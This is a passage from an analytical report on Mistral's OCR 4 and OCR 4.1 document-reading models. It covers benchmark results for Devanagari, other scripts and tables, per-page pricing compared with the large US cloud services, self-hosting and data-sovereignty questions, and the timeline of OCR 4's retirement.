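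The character error rate (CER) understates some of these errors. Unicode stores क्ष as three characters, two consonants and a joining sign, so a model can get the visible letter wrong and still get two of the three stored characters right. A single wrong vowel sign can also change the word, for example from दिन (din, "day") to दीन (dīn, "poor").

### The June 2026 Devanagari study

Singh (2026), in *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, tested ten systems, including Mistral OCR, and ranked them by chrF++. This measure compares short pieces of the output and the reference, and runs from 0 to 100, where higher is better. In its standard form, the pieces are runs of one to six characters, single words and pairs of words. Precision (P) is the share of the output's pieces that also occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's pieces that occur in the output. The software averages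 each over the different lengths of piece and combines them, giving recall more weight:

chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

If a model writes दीन for दिन, two of the three single characters match, but none of the longer character sequences do, and neither does the word. P and R are both (2/3 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.17, which gives a score of 17. The CER for the same mistake is 33%. A wrong character usually lowers chrF++ by several times as many points as it raises CER, because every sequence or word that contains it fails to match.

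For the first part of the study, Singh rendered 100 Hindi sentences from a translation test set as clean images in five fonts. The second part used 300 scans of old printed Sanskrit, each showing a word or short phrase. The last column of the table gives the share of scans with a CER above 50%.

| System | Clean sentences, chrF++ | Real scans, chrF++ | Real scans, median CER (%) | Real scans, bad failures (%) |
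|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.5 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral OCR | 97.6 | 77.6 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.9 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.5 | 58.5 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| EasyOCR | 93.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.3 | 45.4 | 20.3 | 14.7 |
| olmOCR-7B | 93.4 | 40.5 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| Unlimited-OCR | 91.0 | 24.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
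| DeepSeek-OCR | 93.8 | 10.4 | 100.0 | 89.0 |

The systems scored almost the same on the clean images, where Mistral OCR came second by chrF++ but fifth by CER, at 1.87%. On the scans, the scores spanned 76 points, and Mistral OCR came third.

olmOCR-7B, which has the same developers as the English benchmark olmOCR-bench, ranked well in English but fell to 40.5 on the scans. OCR 4's high score on olmOCR-bench is therefore no evidence that it reads Hindi well.

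Mistral OCR read at least half of the scans perfectly, which is why its median error is zero. But it failed badly on 8%, or 24 scans, while Gemini and Claude each failed on about two. Its mean CER was 90.7%, and its output was on average 1.8 times as long as the correct text. If the other 276 outputs had the right length, the 24 failures must have been about 11 times too long:

(1.8 − 0.92) / 0.08 = 11

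Singh does not describe what Mistral OCR wrote in these cases. It may have repeated itself in a loop, as DeepSeek-OCR did on blurred images, or mistaken some scans for pictures. For a picture, Mistral's API returns a placeholder of about 25 characters, such as "![img-0.jpeg](img-0.jpeg)", which alone gives a CER of around 500% for a five-character word. Singh removed layout markers from the outputs before scoring but does not say whether these included Mistral's placeholders.

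Scan quality alone cannot explain the fall from 97.6 to 77.6, because the text also changed from Hindi to Sanskrit, which has more conjuncts, and from sentences to isolated words. Singh acknowledges that single words put systems designed for whole pages at a disadvantage. A customer with full pages of modern Hindi might see a failure rate below 8%, or different kinds of failure.

The paper also does not give the version of Mistral OCR. The paper dates from June 2026, the month Mistral switched its mistral-ocr-latest alias to OCR 4, so the model could have been OCR 4 or an older one.

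Singh classified the errors that four systems, not including Mistral's, made on the clean sentences. EasyOCR, an older type of engine, made 69 of its 197 errors on numerals. The three vision-language models rarely misread numerals but made more mistakes with conjuncts and the nukta. Singh then trained a small model to correct EasyOCR's output, which raised its chrF++ on the clean sentences by about 1.5 points. The same corrector made the output of three other systems worse. Fixing Mistral's Hindi output this way would probably require training a corrector on Mistral's own mistakes.

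### Arabic, Bengali and smaller European languages

The 29-language test comes from *METATR*, a May 2026 paper by Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant of the Paris company Teklia. It compared 16 systems on 453 images from 17 existing collections; 63% of the images were handwritten, and many were centuries old. The paper came out before OCR 4, so the "Mistral OCR" it tested is an older model. The table gives that model's character error rate in nine languages, its rank among the 16 systems and the best result.

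| Language | Mistral OCR, CER (%) | Rank of 16 | Best CER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1.6 | 5 | 0.9 (PeroOCR) |
| Slovenian | 5.4 | 15 | 1.4 (PeroOCR) |
| Norwegian | 17.7 | 4 | 11.5 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Arabic | 19.4 | 4 | 13.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Bengali | 23.0 | 9 | 6.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Hindi | 33.7 | 12 | 7.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Bulgarian | 34.5 | 13 | 4.6 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Finnish | 75.2 | 7 | 19.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
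| Greek | 84.2 | 8 | 24.2 (Churro) |

(Churro had an advantage, because its training data closely resembled many of the test pages.)

The documents differ too much for the error rates to show which languages are hardest for Mistral. In English, the model got 4.0% of characters wrong on a set of modern handwriting but 57.9% across all English pages. In Arabic, it got 2.3% wrong on modern printed news, the lowest rate of any system, but far more on pages that included manuscripts from as early as the ninth century.

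The ranks are more informative, since all the systems were tested on the same pages. Mistral OCR ranked near the top in Arabic and Norwegian and in the lower half in Hindi and Bulgarian. In Hindi, even Mistral Small, one of the company's general-purpose models, did better, with 19.2%. But most languages in the test had only about ten pages, so one or two bad pages can move a system several places. Singh's study, which used different pages and rivals, ranked Mistral OCR third of ten in Hindi's script.

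### Manuscripts

Press coverage of OCR 4 linked rare languages with old handwriting. *Mistral lance OCR 4, une IA capable de déchiffrer les manuscrits* (Cadot, 2026), an article on the French technology site Numerama, presented it as an AI that can decipher manuscripts and 170 languages. Microsoft also advertises accurate reading of cursive in its catalogue.

In figures from Boillet and colleagues, Mistral OCR's 43.6% error rate on handwritten pages was the third lowest of the 16, after Gemini 3 Pro (28.5%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (31.2%). All three rates are too high for an archive to rely on the text without checking it. Boillet and colleagues write that Mistral's models do especially badly on handwriting, but their figures support this only for the general-purpose models. The prospects are better for easier material, such as a collection of handwritten English documents on which Mistral OCR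 got 4.7% of characters wrong.

### Scripts without a published Mistral test

The only outside results by language known to be for OCR 4 come from a benchmark of French documents. The rest are for older Mistral models or a version that the testers did not name. Some regions have no outside results. METATR includes no language from sub-Saharan Africa. *GlotOCR Bench* covers African scripts such as Ethiopic, N'Ko and Vai but does not test Mistral's models. The October 2026 study by Alsubhi and colleagues, which uses 174 pages of Arabic, including handwriting and calligraphy, does not test them either.

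Results for other systems are a reason for caution. In the 148 scripts least common on the web, the best systems that Kargaran and colleagues tested read only 7.7% of the samples to the study's standard. On average over all the scripts, 68% of the outputs were in the wrong script, such as Devanagari for Gujarati text. The systems seldom returned an empty page when they failed. Singh dropped LlamaIndex's parser from the comparison because it returned Latin letters for every Devanagari image.

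An employee who does not know Gujarati may not notice such a substitution. Software can detect it easily, because Unicode gives each script its own ranges of character numbers, so a program can check whether the characters belong to the expected script. This check does not detect wrong words in the right script, so a company still needs someone who reads the language to compare a sample of pages with the originals.

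## Price, self-hosting and the pitch to European companies

OCR 4 cost twice as much as OCR 3. Mistral charged $4 per 1,000 pages through its API, up from $2, and $2 through its batch service, up from $1. The batch service is for customers who can submit many documents together and wait for the results, and any offer of OCR 4 "from $2" refers to the batch price. Document AI, which uses a second model to fill in the customer's fields, cost $5. Mistral's *OCR 3* gives a price of $3 for annotated pages, the same kind of product as Document AI.

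For one million pages, the bills are:

| | OCR 3 | OCR 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| API | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Annotations or Document AI | $3,000 | $5,000 |

Mistral AI's API price for OCR quadrupled in under 16 months, from $1 per 1,000 pages in March 2025 to $4 for OCR 4. The price of extracting structured fields rose less, because Mistral already charged $3 per 1,000 annotated pages for OCR 2.

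Customers who used the alias mistral-ocr-latest may have paid more on their next bill, even if they requested none of the new features. A company that sent a million pages a month through the alias would have paid $4,000 instead of $2,000, assuming Mistral billed it at the new model's price. Customers who did not need blocks could request OCR 3 by name. Mistral still listed it as generally available, at $2 per 1,000 pages, after OCR 4.1 came out.

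Prices did not change with OCR 4.1. The August 2026 version of Mistral's *Pricing* lists the new model at $4 and $5, and Mistral's euro prices are €3.50 and €4.38.

### The same pages at Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Whether $4 is cheap depends on the job. The large cloud companies sell the extraction of plain text and of page structure as separate services at very different prices, while Mistral charges $4 with or without blocks.

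According to Google Cloud's *Document AI pricing*, plain OCR costs $1.50 per 1,000 pages, with the first 1,000 pages each month free. Google's Layout Parser, which also splits documents into passages for search, costs $10 per 1,000 pages, and a custom extractor, which fills in fields the customer defines, costs $30.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a similar pricing structure. *Amazon Textract pricing* lists plain text at $1.50 and tables at $15, with layout included free. The layout feature is the closest match to OCR 4's blocks, since AWS describes it as extracting titles, paragraphs, lists, figures and footers in reading order. Customers can also write questions to extract particular facts from a page, for $15.

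Microsoft's prices are less clear. A customer on its support forum was unsure whether 1,000 pages cost $1.50 or $10, and was told that about $1.50 covers basic text recognition through the Read service, including "basic layout extraction". But Microsoft's *Accelerate information extraction from documents* puts the Layout model in the same price group as the ready-made models for invoices and receipts, separate from Read, so $10 is the likelier price for extracting tables and titles. For custom fields, Parthasarathy (2024) announced a price cut from $50 to $30 in *Unlock Unprecedented Value with Azure AI Document Intelligence Custom Extraction*.

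At these list prices, the first million pages in a month would cost:

| Job | Mistral OCR 4 | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | $4,000 (batch $2,000) | $1,500 | $1,500 | about $1,500 |
| Text with layout and tables | $4,000 (batch $2,000) | $10,000 | $15,000 | probably $10,000 |
| Fields the customer chooses | $5,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 (2024 price) |

OCR 4 is therefore expensive for plain text but cheap for structured content such as tables. A company that only wants to make an archive searchable pays more with Mistral, even with the batch discount, and the gap widens with volume because Google and Amazon lower their text price to $0.60 per 1,000 pages for the largest customers. Processing ten million pages of plain text in a month costs $6,900 with Amazon and $20,000 with Mistral's batch discount. If the pages contain tables, Amazon charges $105,000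 and Mistral charges $40,000 without the discount.

Specialized services can cost more or less than Mistral's. Google's invoice parser charges ten cents for each document of up to ten pages, so a million one-page invoices cost $100,000. Amazon's service for invoices and receipts costs $10,000 for the same million, and Mistral's Document AI costs $5,000. For companies that only need to check whether contracts have signatures, Amazon charges $3.50 per 1,000 pages, slightly less than OCR 4's non-batch price, and returns the location and a confidence score for each signature.

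The two American companies closest to Mistral's price are selling newer products. Amazon charges $8.50 for extraction with Textract Insights and $40 for a custom format with up to 30 fields, but offers the service in only two US regions, which rules it out for many European companies. Microsoft's *Pricing for Azure Content Understanding in Foundry Tools* gives an example in which 1,000 invoice pages cost $5 for layout and $1.54 for filling in the fields. In a second example, which includes confidence scores and the source of each value, the total is $8.37. Microsoft stresses that these figures are illustrations. If the real prices are similar, Mistral is only slightly cheaper than Microsoft, and Microsoft's customers get more for the extra money, because Mistral's Document AI returns fields without coordinates and Mistral describes no confidence scores for them.

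When people check the output, the parser's fee is a minor part of the cost. In the invented 100-page batch from the earlier threshold comparison, checking every word that scored below 0.95 took 75 minutes. At $20 an hour, that is $250 per 1,000 pages. A parser that cut checking time by 4% would save $10 per 1,000 pages, more than the $6 difference between OCR 4 and Google's Layout Parser. The fee matters more for large archives that nobody will proofread.

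### What Rogo and Anaqua reported

Mistral's launch post includes statements from two customers. Aidan Donohue, an AI engineer at the financial-research company Rogo, said OCR 4 matched the accuracy of "the leading agentic document parsers" on questions about financial documents full of charts and figures, at about one-eighth of the cost and one-seventeenth of the delay. Ivan Mihailov, an AI engineer at Anaqua, which manages patents and other intellectual property for companies, said "Mistral OCR" was about four times faster per page than Anaqua's current provider.

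Neither engineer published a test or named the competing products. Rogo compared OCR 4 with agentic parsers, which typically use a language model to process each page in several steps and so cost more than tools that read it once. If Rogo paid $4 per 1,000 pages, the parsers it tested cost about $32, roughly three times as much as Google's Layout Parser. The eightfold saving therefore does not apply to a company that would otherwise buy an ordinary cloud service. The Next Web's *Mistral OCR 4 targets the enterprise back office* (2026) says Rogo was comparing OCR 4 with its "old provider", a detail that is not in Donohue's statement.

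Anaqua's statement covers only speed, and Mihailov did not mention accuracy. Speed matters to a company with large volumes and legal deadlines, but it doesn't help if the parser misreads a deadline. Mistral also lists "real-time/latency-sensitive processing" among the uses it does not intend for OCR 4. The statement is therefore better read as evidence of how fast OCR 4 processes large batches than of how long someone at a service desk would wait for a single page.

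### One container, by arrangement

Enterprise customers, and only they, could also run OCR 4 on their own machines, but they had to contact Mistral's sales team to get it. Mistral supplied it as a single container, a package that holds a program and the software it depends on so that it runs the same way on different servers. According to Mistral's *Pricing*, as of November 2026, private deployments are part of the Enterprise plan and commercial self-hosting requires a Mistral licence.

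Mistral had already offered its first OCR model "selectively" for self-hosting in March 2025, to organizations with highly sensitive documents, and OCR 3 also had a self-hosting option.

OCR 4 was not an open model, even though companies could host it themselves. Mistral's price list labels models "Open" if anyone can download their weights, and its OCR models do not have that label. Mistral's *Deployment* describes local installation only for open-weight models and directs buyers of commercial ones to cloud providers or to Mistral Compute, the company's own cloud. A company that wanted the OCR 4 container therefore had to ask a salesperson for the technical requirements.

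Most of those requirements are not public. Mistral calls OCR 4 "small" and "compact" but does not give its parameter count, the memory it needs, the graphics cards it runs on or the number of pages it can process per minute. Microsoft repeats the single-container claim in its Azure catalogue, also without giving hardware requirements. A program in one container can use several graphics cards, so the claim does not mean that one card is enough. Mistral claimed that its first OCR model could process up to 2,000 pages a minute on one node. At that rate, a million pages would take 8 hours and 20 minutes. Mistral made no such claim for OCR 4 in the launch post.

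Mistral does not publish a price for the container either, but the API price gives a ceiling for anyone hoping to save money. A million pages a month cost $48,000 a year through the API and $24,000 in batch. The licence, the servers and the staff to run them would together have to cost less than that. At 10,000 pages a month, the API bill is only $480 a year, and a company would choose self-hosting for confidentiality. (Downloadable rivals can avoid the licence fee, though the servers and staff still cost money.)

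Mistral recommends self-hosting in its description of plain extraction but does not mention it for Document AI. However, Document AI's second model, Mistral Small 4, is open under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A company could therefore run both models on its own servers, though it would have to write the software that connects them.

Before signing, a customer would also want to know whether the container contacts Mistral. Datalab, which sells the rival model Chandra, says in its documentation that its container regularly reports how many requests it has processed. Customers who need an air-gapped system, with no connection to outside networks, can ask for a different version. Mistral has not published a comparable description for OCR 4. It also does not explain what happens to a customer's container when it deprecates the model. Mistral has listed OCR 4 as deprecated since 29 September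 and recommends OCR 4.1 for new integrations.

Microsoft also offers self-hosting. It sells containers for its document service, including disconnected ones with a yearly fee and a page limit. The containers cover text recognition, ready-made models and custom fields. A bank that already uses Microsoft's service in the cloud may find it easier to move that service in-house than to switch to Mistral.

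### Where the documents go

If a company runs the container on its own hardware without an outside connection, it can process scans of contracts or patient files without sending them to Mistral or a cloud provider. Neither could then lose the files or receive an order to hand them over.

Self-hosting protects only the reading step. OCR turns scans into text that anyone with access can search in seconds, so a poorly secured search index can expose more than the scans did. If the company's chat assistant relies on a model in another company's cloud, each question sends the relevant passages there. In the invoice example, the container could read the page without sending it outside the company's network, but the sentence with the 750.00 due would still leave the network when an employee asked such an assistant about it.

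A customer's "own infrastructure" can also mean rented machines. According to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), most of the company's customers run its models "inside their own data centers and cloud environments". If a customer runs the container in its Amazon account, the pages are on Amazon's computers.

Customers of the hosted API have less control. According to Mistral's *Regional inference*, the company does not commit to a processing location for requests sent to its default address, so even a French customer has no guarantee that its documents stay in Europe. To get that guarantee, the customer has to use a separate EU address, which Mistral made generally available on 11 August 2026.

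The EU service uses data centers in the EU and in countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway and Switzerland. But account settings, billing and usage records may be stored elsewhere, and Mistral allows limited transfers to subcontractors outside the region. A separate setting controls whether Mistral keeps documents after processing, so a customer that wants the EU service and no retention has to arrange both.

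Mistral also charges 10% more for regional processing. It describes the surcharge in terms of tokens, but Opper's *Mistral OCR 4.1* lists a European route at $4.40 per 1,000 pages, compared with $4 for the ordinary one. The batch service, priced at $2 per 1,000 pages, is not available at the EU address, so a company that insists on European processing pays $4,400 for a million pages instead of $2,000. The company also cannot use Mistral's file storage there, and has to send each document inside the request or provide a web address for it.

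In the August price list, Mistral also advertises "Enterprise APIs", which add regional controls, guaranteed service levels and premium support to "select APIs" for 75% above the list price. Mistral does not say which APIs are included. If OCR is, a million pages would cost $7,000.

### Why European companies worry about US clouds

The main legal concern is the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018. It requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a warrant or other valid legal order, even if the data is stored abroad. US investigators can therefore seek files held in a Frankfurt or Paris data center if an American company controls them, though the company can contest the order in court.

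Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, though the regulation allows transfers on other grounds. A cloud provider could therefore receive a US order that conflicts with its duties in Europe. The article covers only personal data, so it would not protect a confidential contract that contains none.

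Encryption solves less of this problem for OCR than for storage. A company can encrypt its archive with a key that the cloud provider does not have, but OCR needs the decrypted page, so the page is readable on the provider's machines while the model processes it.

US authorities may also be able to demand data from a French company. The CLOUD Act depends on US jurisdiction over a company and the company's control of the data, so it can apply to foreign companies that do business in the United States, as Mistral does. Mistral also offers an endpoint in US data centers. Whether a US court could order it to produce documents processed in Europe would depend on the facts of the case. French authorities have their own powers to demand data.

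The practical risk of disclosure is probably small for most supplier invoices. But defense contractors and hospitals may rule out a vendor over even a remote chance of it, and their lawyers will find it easiest to approve a container that runs on their own hardware.

### OCR as a way into larger contracts

At $4 per 1,000 pages, customers would have to send Mistral 2.5 billion pages a year to bring in $10 million. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that funding talks valued the company at nearly €20 billion. Mistral gave no revenue figure for OCR in the launch post or its August announcement, but per-page fees alone are unlikely to account for much of that valuation.

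Mistral may gain more from what OCR customers buy afterwards than from OCR itself. A company's contracts, reports and invoices must be converted to text before a language model can answer questions about them, and the supplier that converts them is well placed to sell the language model too. The Next Web likewise argues that a cheap document reader "pulls customers into the rest of its stack".

Search Toolkit, the search framework discussed earlier, fits this plan. It is free and open source, but Mistral charges for the OCR model it recommends using with it. Mistral presented the framework at its AI Now Summit in May 2026 and offers it as a public preview. The software covers importing documents, finding passages and evaluating the results. Mistral describes it as "composable", meaning that developers can combine its parts as they need. Two weeks after releasing OCR 4, the company demonstrated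 the two products together in the webinar *OCR4 in production* (2026).

Pricing is another reason for customers to stay with Mistral. In Libraries, a tool that lets Mistral's AI agents use a company's documents, OCR costs $3 per 1,000 pages, compared with $4 through the API. Customers also pay $1 per million tokens for indexing and a cent for each call. Mistral does not specify which OCR model Libraries uses, so the output may not match the API's.

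The other part of the pitch is independence from American suppliers. According to The Next Web, Mistral sells itself as "Europe's sovereign alternative to American AI" and has Airbus, BMW and EDF as customers for its industrial AI. In August, Mistral announced plans to build up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, supported by customers who commit to buying some of it for several years. The heads of four European organizations endorsed the plan: the chip-equipment maker ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM, the travel-technology company Amadeus and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts.

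These endorsements are weak evidence about OCR 4. None of the four mentions document processing, and only CMA CGM's describes how Mistral's products are being used, by thousands of employees in areas such as customer care. ASML also has a financial interest in Mistral because it led the company's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025.

Mistral made its strongest promise of independence months after releasing OCR 4, and for a different model. On 6 October 2026, it introduced Mistral Large 4, a general-purpose model trained in its own European data centers. It promised to release the weights and to operate a European service "independently of other digital service providers and under European law". Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia processors, so it still relies on American hardware.

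In August, Mistral had argued that open weights let customers see inside a model, adapt it and keep what they build with it. The OCR 4 container came with none of these guarantees. Self-hosting keeps documents private, but the customer still depends on Mistral for the licence and any improvements to the model.

### Selling through Microsoft and Amazon

Mistral promoted independence from American technology companies but also sold OCR 4 through two of them. The model was available in Microsoft Foundry and Amazon SageMaker from the start, and Mistral announced that Snowflake, an American data company, would follow. Microsoft's catalogue labels OCR 4 "Direct from Azure", which means that Microsoft hosts and sells the model itself. Customers who buy it there have a contract with Microsoft and send their pages to Microsoft's servers.

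| Where OCR 4 ran | Who ran the machines | Price per 1,000 pages | Location of processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's default API | Mistral | $4, or $2 in batch | No commitment |
| Mistral's EU API | Mistral | Probably $4.40, no batch | EU and nearby countries, with limited exceptions |
| Microsoft Foundry or Amazon SageMaker | Microsoft or Amazon | Set by the reseller | Depends on the service and region |
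| Container | The customer or its cloud provider | Negotiated | Chosen by the customer |

Mistral has good commercial reasons to sell through the American channels. Many European companies already keep their documents with Microsoft or Amazon, have approved them as suppliers and can add a model to an existing bill. The Next Web calls Microsoft's support a distribution channel that Mistral "could never build alone". For a company that already stores its scans with Microsoft, using OCR 4 in Foundry need not weaken confidentiality much, because a US order could reach the scans whether or not OCR 4 processes them.

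The argument against these sales is that they do little for European independence. An American company still controls the documents and Mistral's access to the customer. Microsoft and Amazon both sell their own document services, so they can promote a competing product beside Mistral's or stop offering the model. Google Cloud, which sold OCR 2, may be an example of how such channels change. Mistral did not list it among the places to buy OCR 4 and gave no reason. Olivier Sichel, who heads Caisse des Dépôts, endorsed Mistral's August plan with the words "Innovating without relying on foreign actors is an imperative for Europe," a standard that would rule out buying OCR 4 from Microsoft.

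The commercial case is stronger as long as customers can choose between a hosted service and self-hosting. A company that wants convenience can buy from Microsoft, and one that needs to keep its files away from American providers can ask for the container. But Mistral published a price only for its API, and customers who want the container have to use a contact form. A small law firm or town hall with sensitive files may be too small a customer to get it, which would leave only the hosted services.

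## June to November 2026: outside tests and the replacement by OCR 4.1

Between June and November 2026, three companies that sell or publish competing models, Pulse, LightOn and LlamaIndex, published scores for OCR 4 or its successor. Only Pulse's score is for OCR 4. The others are for OCR 4.1, which took over the general model names after just over three weeks.

### Pulse's table test

Pulse ran OCR 4 through its own table benchmark on launch day and published the result on 25 June. Sid and Ritvik (2026), in *Evaluating Mistral OCR 4 on PulseBench-Tab*, ranked it second of nine systems:

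| System | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra 2 | Pulse | 93.5 |
| OCR 4 | Mistral | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 | Google | 81.5 |
| LlamaParse, agentic mode | LlamaIndex | 79.8 |
| Agentic mode | Reducto | 79.5 |
| Standard mode | Reducto | 71.8 |

The benchmark described in *PulseBench-Tab* (Pandey, Manchkanti and colleagues, 2026) has 1,820 images of single tables in nine languages. The tables come from 380 documents, such as financial filings and government reports, and 48.1% of them contain merged cells. Human annotators wrote the reference version of each table in HTML.

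The score, called T-LAG, works on pairs of neighboring cells. The software lists every pair in the reference, such as "Charge" with 1,200.00 below it, and every pair in the output. It then matches the two lists to make the total similarity as high as possible, comparing horizontal pairs only with horizontal ones and vertical pairs only with vertical ones. An empty cell matches only another empty cell. For other cells the formula is:

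similarity = (1 − edit distance / length of the longer text)⁷

The similarity of two pairs is the product of the similarities of their cells. If the matched pairs add up to S, then:

T-LAG = 2S / (pairs in the reference + pairs in the output)

If a parser puts the 450.00 credit under "Charge" and leaves the "Credit" cell empty, four of the small invoice table's 12 pairs no longer match. T-LAG is then 16/24, or 0.67, while TEDS, the table measure in OmniDocBench, is 0.85. If the parser instead reads 1,200.00 as 1,700.00, the seventh power reduces that cell's similarity from 0.875 to 0.39, so T-LAG is 0.80, compared with 0.99 for TEDS. Someone who reads a score of 86.2 as the percentage of correct cells will therefore underestimate the parser's accuracy.

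Pulse built the benchmark and came first on it, so its own score warrants more caution than OCR 4's. Pulse's model may follow the same conventions as the reference tables, which annotators wrote using a 40-page guideline. Pulse had no obvious reason to favor Mistral, so OCR 4's second place is more believable.

Sid and Ritvik do not give the share of tables for which OCR 4 returned nothing. Pandey and colleagues report this share for the systems they tested and leave those tables out of each system's average. Reducto's agentic mode returned nothing for 21.2% of the tables and still came fourth in their ranking. Sid and Ritvik also do not give the API settings they used or scores by language, although Arabic and Korean tables had caused several of the earlier systems serious trouble.

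### The replacement

Mistral AI's changelog gives the dates on which OCR 4.1 replaced OCR 4:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 23 June | Mistral releases OCR 4 and points mistral-ocr-latest to it |
| 16 July | Mistral releases OCR 4.1 and points mistral-ocr-latest and mistral-ocr-4 to it |
| 31 August | OCR 4.1 becomes generally available |
| 29 September | Mistral declares OCR 4.0 deprecated |
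| 30 September | Mistral retires OCR 4.0 |

After 16 July, only the full identifier, mistral-ocr-4-0, still reached the launch model. The shorter mistral-ocr-4 and the other general name both led to OCR 4.1, which Mistral labeled a public preview for about the first six weeks.

Customers who had pinned the version by using its full identifier got one day's notice in the changelog, though Mistral may have warned them earlier by other means. In the same entry, Mistral gave users of GLM 5.2, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, until 31 October. OCR 4.1 cost the same as OCR 4, and changing the identifier takes a minute. But a company that had tested OCR 4 on its own invoices and chosen a confidence threshold had to do both again, which takes longer, or accept results it had not tested.

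The changelog entry for OCR 4.1 mentions one new feature, confidence scores for blocks, and Mistral's page for the model gives no accuracy figures. Neither explains whether Mistral retrained the model or whether it reads pages differently. As a precaution, users can keep a few hundred pages with checked transcriptions and test every new version on them.

The retirement also makes the launch results harder to check. Mistral did not publish the documents or outputs from its preference study, and since 30 September nobody has been able to produce new OCR 4 outputs through Mistral's API. Running olmOCR-bench on mistral-ocr-latest now tests a different model, so the result cannot be used to check OCR 4's launch score of 85.20.

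OCR 4 may still be available outside Mistral's own service. Microsoft Azure listed mistral-ocr-4-0 in its catalogue in early July. Mistral's changelog covers only Mistral's own service, so Azure customers would have to check the retirement date with Microsoft. A working copy on Azure or in a customer's own container would let someone repeat the public benchmarks.

OCR 4.1 seems to have remained Mistral's current OCR model through the autumn. In mid-November, the changelog listed no newer one, although its October entries included Mistral Large 4 and a family of speech models.

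### ParseBench

The most detailed outside results for OCR 4.1 come from LlamaIndex's report on its own document model, OCRia-1. In it, Rangapur and colleagues ran OCR 4.1 and seven open models on three benchmarks and used published scores for a fourth benchmark.

One of the three is ParseBench, which LlamaIndex also created. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench*, collected 2,078 pages, mainly from insurance, finance and government documents. The benchmark scores five abilities, four of which LlamaIndex tested here:

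- For tables, half the score measures how well the grid of cells matches the reference. The other half treats each row as a record whose values belong to column headers.
- For charts, the parser has to write out the data as a table. The software checks up to ten points per chart, normally allowing an error of 1% where the chart does not print the value.
- For text, the tests look for missing or invented words and sentences, wrong digits and wrong reading order.
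- For formatting, they check headings and marks that can change the meaning, such as strikethrough, superscripts and bold.

Moving the invoice's 450.00 credit under "Charge" leaves only the description correct in the toner row, so the record half of the table score is (1 + 1/3)/2, or 0.67. Swapping the headers "Charge" and "Credit" instead gives 0.33, because both rows then have the wrong amounts. Reordering whole columns together with their headers doesn't lower this half of the score.

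| Part | OCR 4.1 | OCRia-1 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.89 (Chandra OCR 2) |
| Charts | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.66 (LightOnOCR-3) |
| Formatting | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.68 (Surya OCR 2) |
| Text | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 (Infinity-Parser2-Pro and dots.mocr) |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.75 (Chandra OCR 2 and LightOnOCR-3) |

OCR 4.1 read plain text as well as any system in the comparison and came third on formatting. On charts, it was well behind the leaders but far ahead of four models that scored 0.15 or less. Tables were its weak point, where only olmOCR 2 scored lower, at 0.73.

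LlamaIndex used ParseBench's own table measure as a reward when training OCRia-1, and some of the chart rewards followed the benchmark's chart rules. This may explain part of OCRia-1's lead, but it does not explain why six other systems also beat OCR 4.1 on tables.

ParseBench allows a rough comparison with the commercial services that Mistral competes with on price. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems in the spring, none of them Mistral's. The last column below is the average score on the benchmark's four parts, out of 100.

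| System | Tables | Charts | Formatting | Text | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR 4.1 | 74 | 40 | 66 | 90 | 68 |
| Reducto | 70.3 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 86.4 | 67.6 |
| Azure Document Intelligence | 86.0 | 1.6 | 51.9 | 84.9 | 56.1 |
| Google Cloud Document AI | 55.1 | 1.4 | 50.5 | 83.7 | 47.7 |
| Amazon Textract | 84.6 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 74.8 | 42.3 |

The two sets of results come from separate papers, so small differences mean little. But Microsoft and Amazon led OCR 4.1 by more than ten points on tables, and they charge much more than Mistral for that feature. A bank that processes statements could find the higher price worthwhile. For reports full of charts, OCR 4.1 was far better than any of the three large cloud services.

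### Difficult French pages

OCR 4.1 did poorly on fr-bench-pdf2md, a benchmark of 721 difficult French pages that Bruno Rigal and colleagues published in 2026. The benchmark has 2,318 pass-or-fail tests like those in olmOCR-bench. OCR 4.1 passed 54.1% of them, compared with 72.1% for OCRia-1 and 71.4% for LightOnOCR-3.

| Type of page | OCR 4.1 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Forms | 39.4 | 49.6 (LightOnOCR-3) |
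| Graphics | 55.8 | 78.5 (OCRia-1) |
| Handwriting | 11.5 | 41.2 (LightOnOCR-3) |
| Long tables, first set | 69.4 | 83.2 (OCRia-1) |
| Long tables, second set | 59.8 | 81.9 (OCRia-1) |
| Multiple columns | 73.3 | 84.8 (olmOCR 2) |
| Tiny text | 57.4 | 83.2 (LightOnOCR-3) |

OCR 4.1's overall score of 54.1% has a margin of error of at least two points, so it is statistically tied with Infinity-Parser2-Pro (54.9%) and LightOnOCR-2 (53.5%). Its gap to the leaders is far too large to be due to chance. The benchmark consists of difficult pages, so the score can't be used to predict how well OCR 4.1 reads an ordinary French letter.

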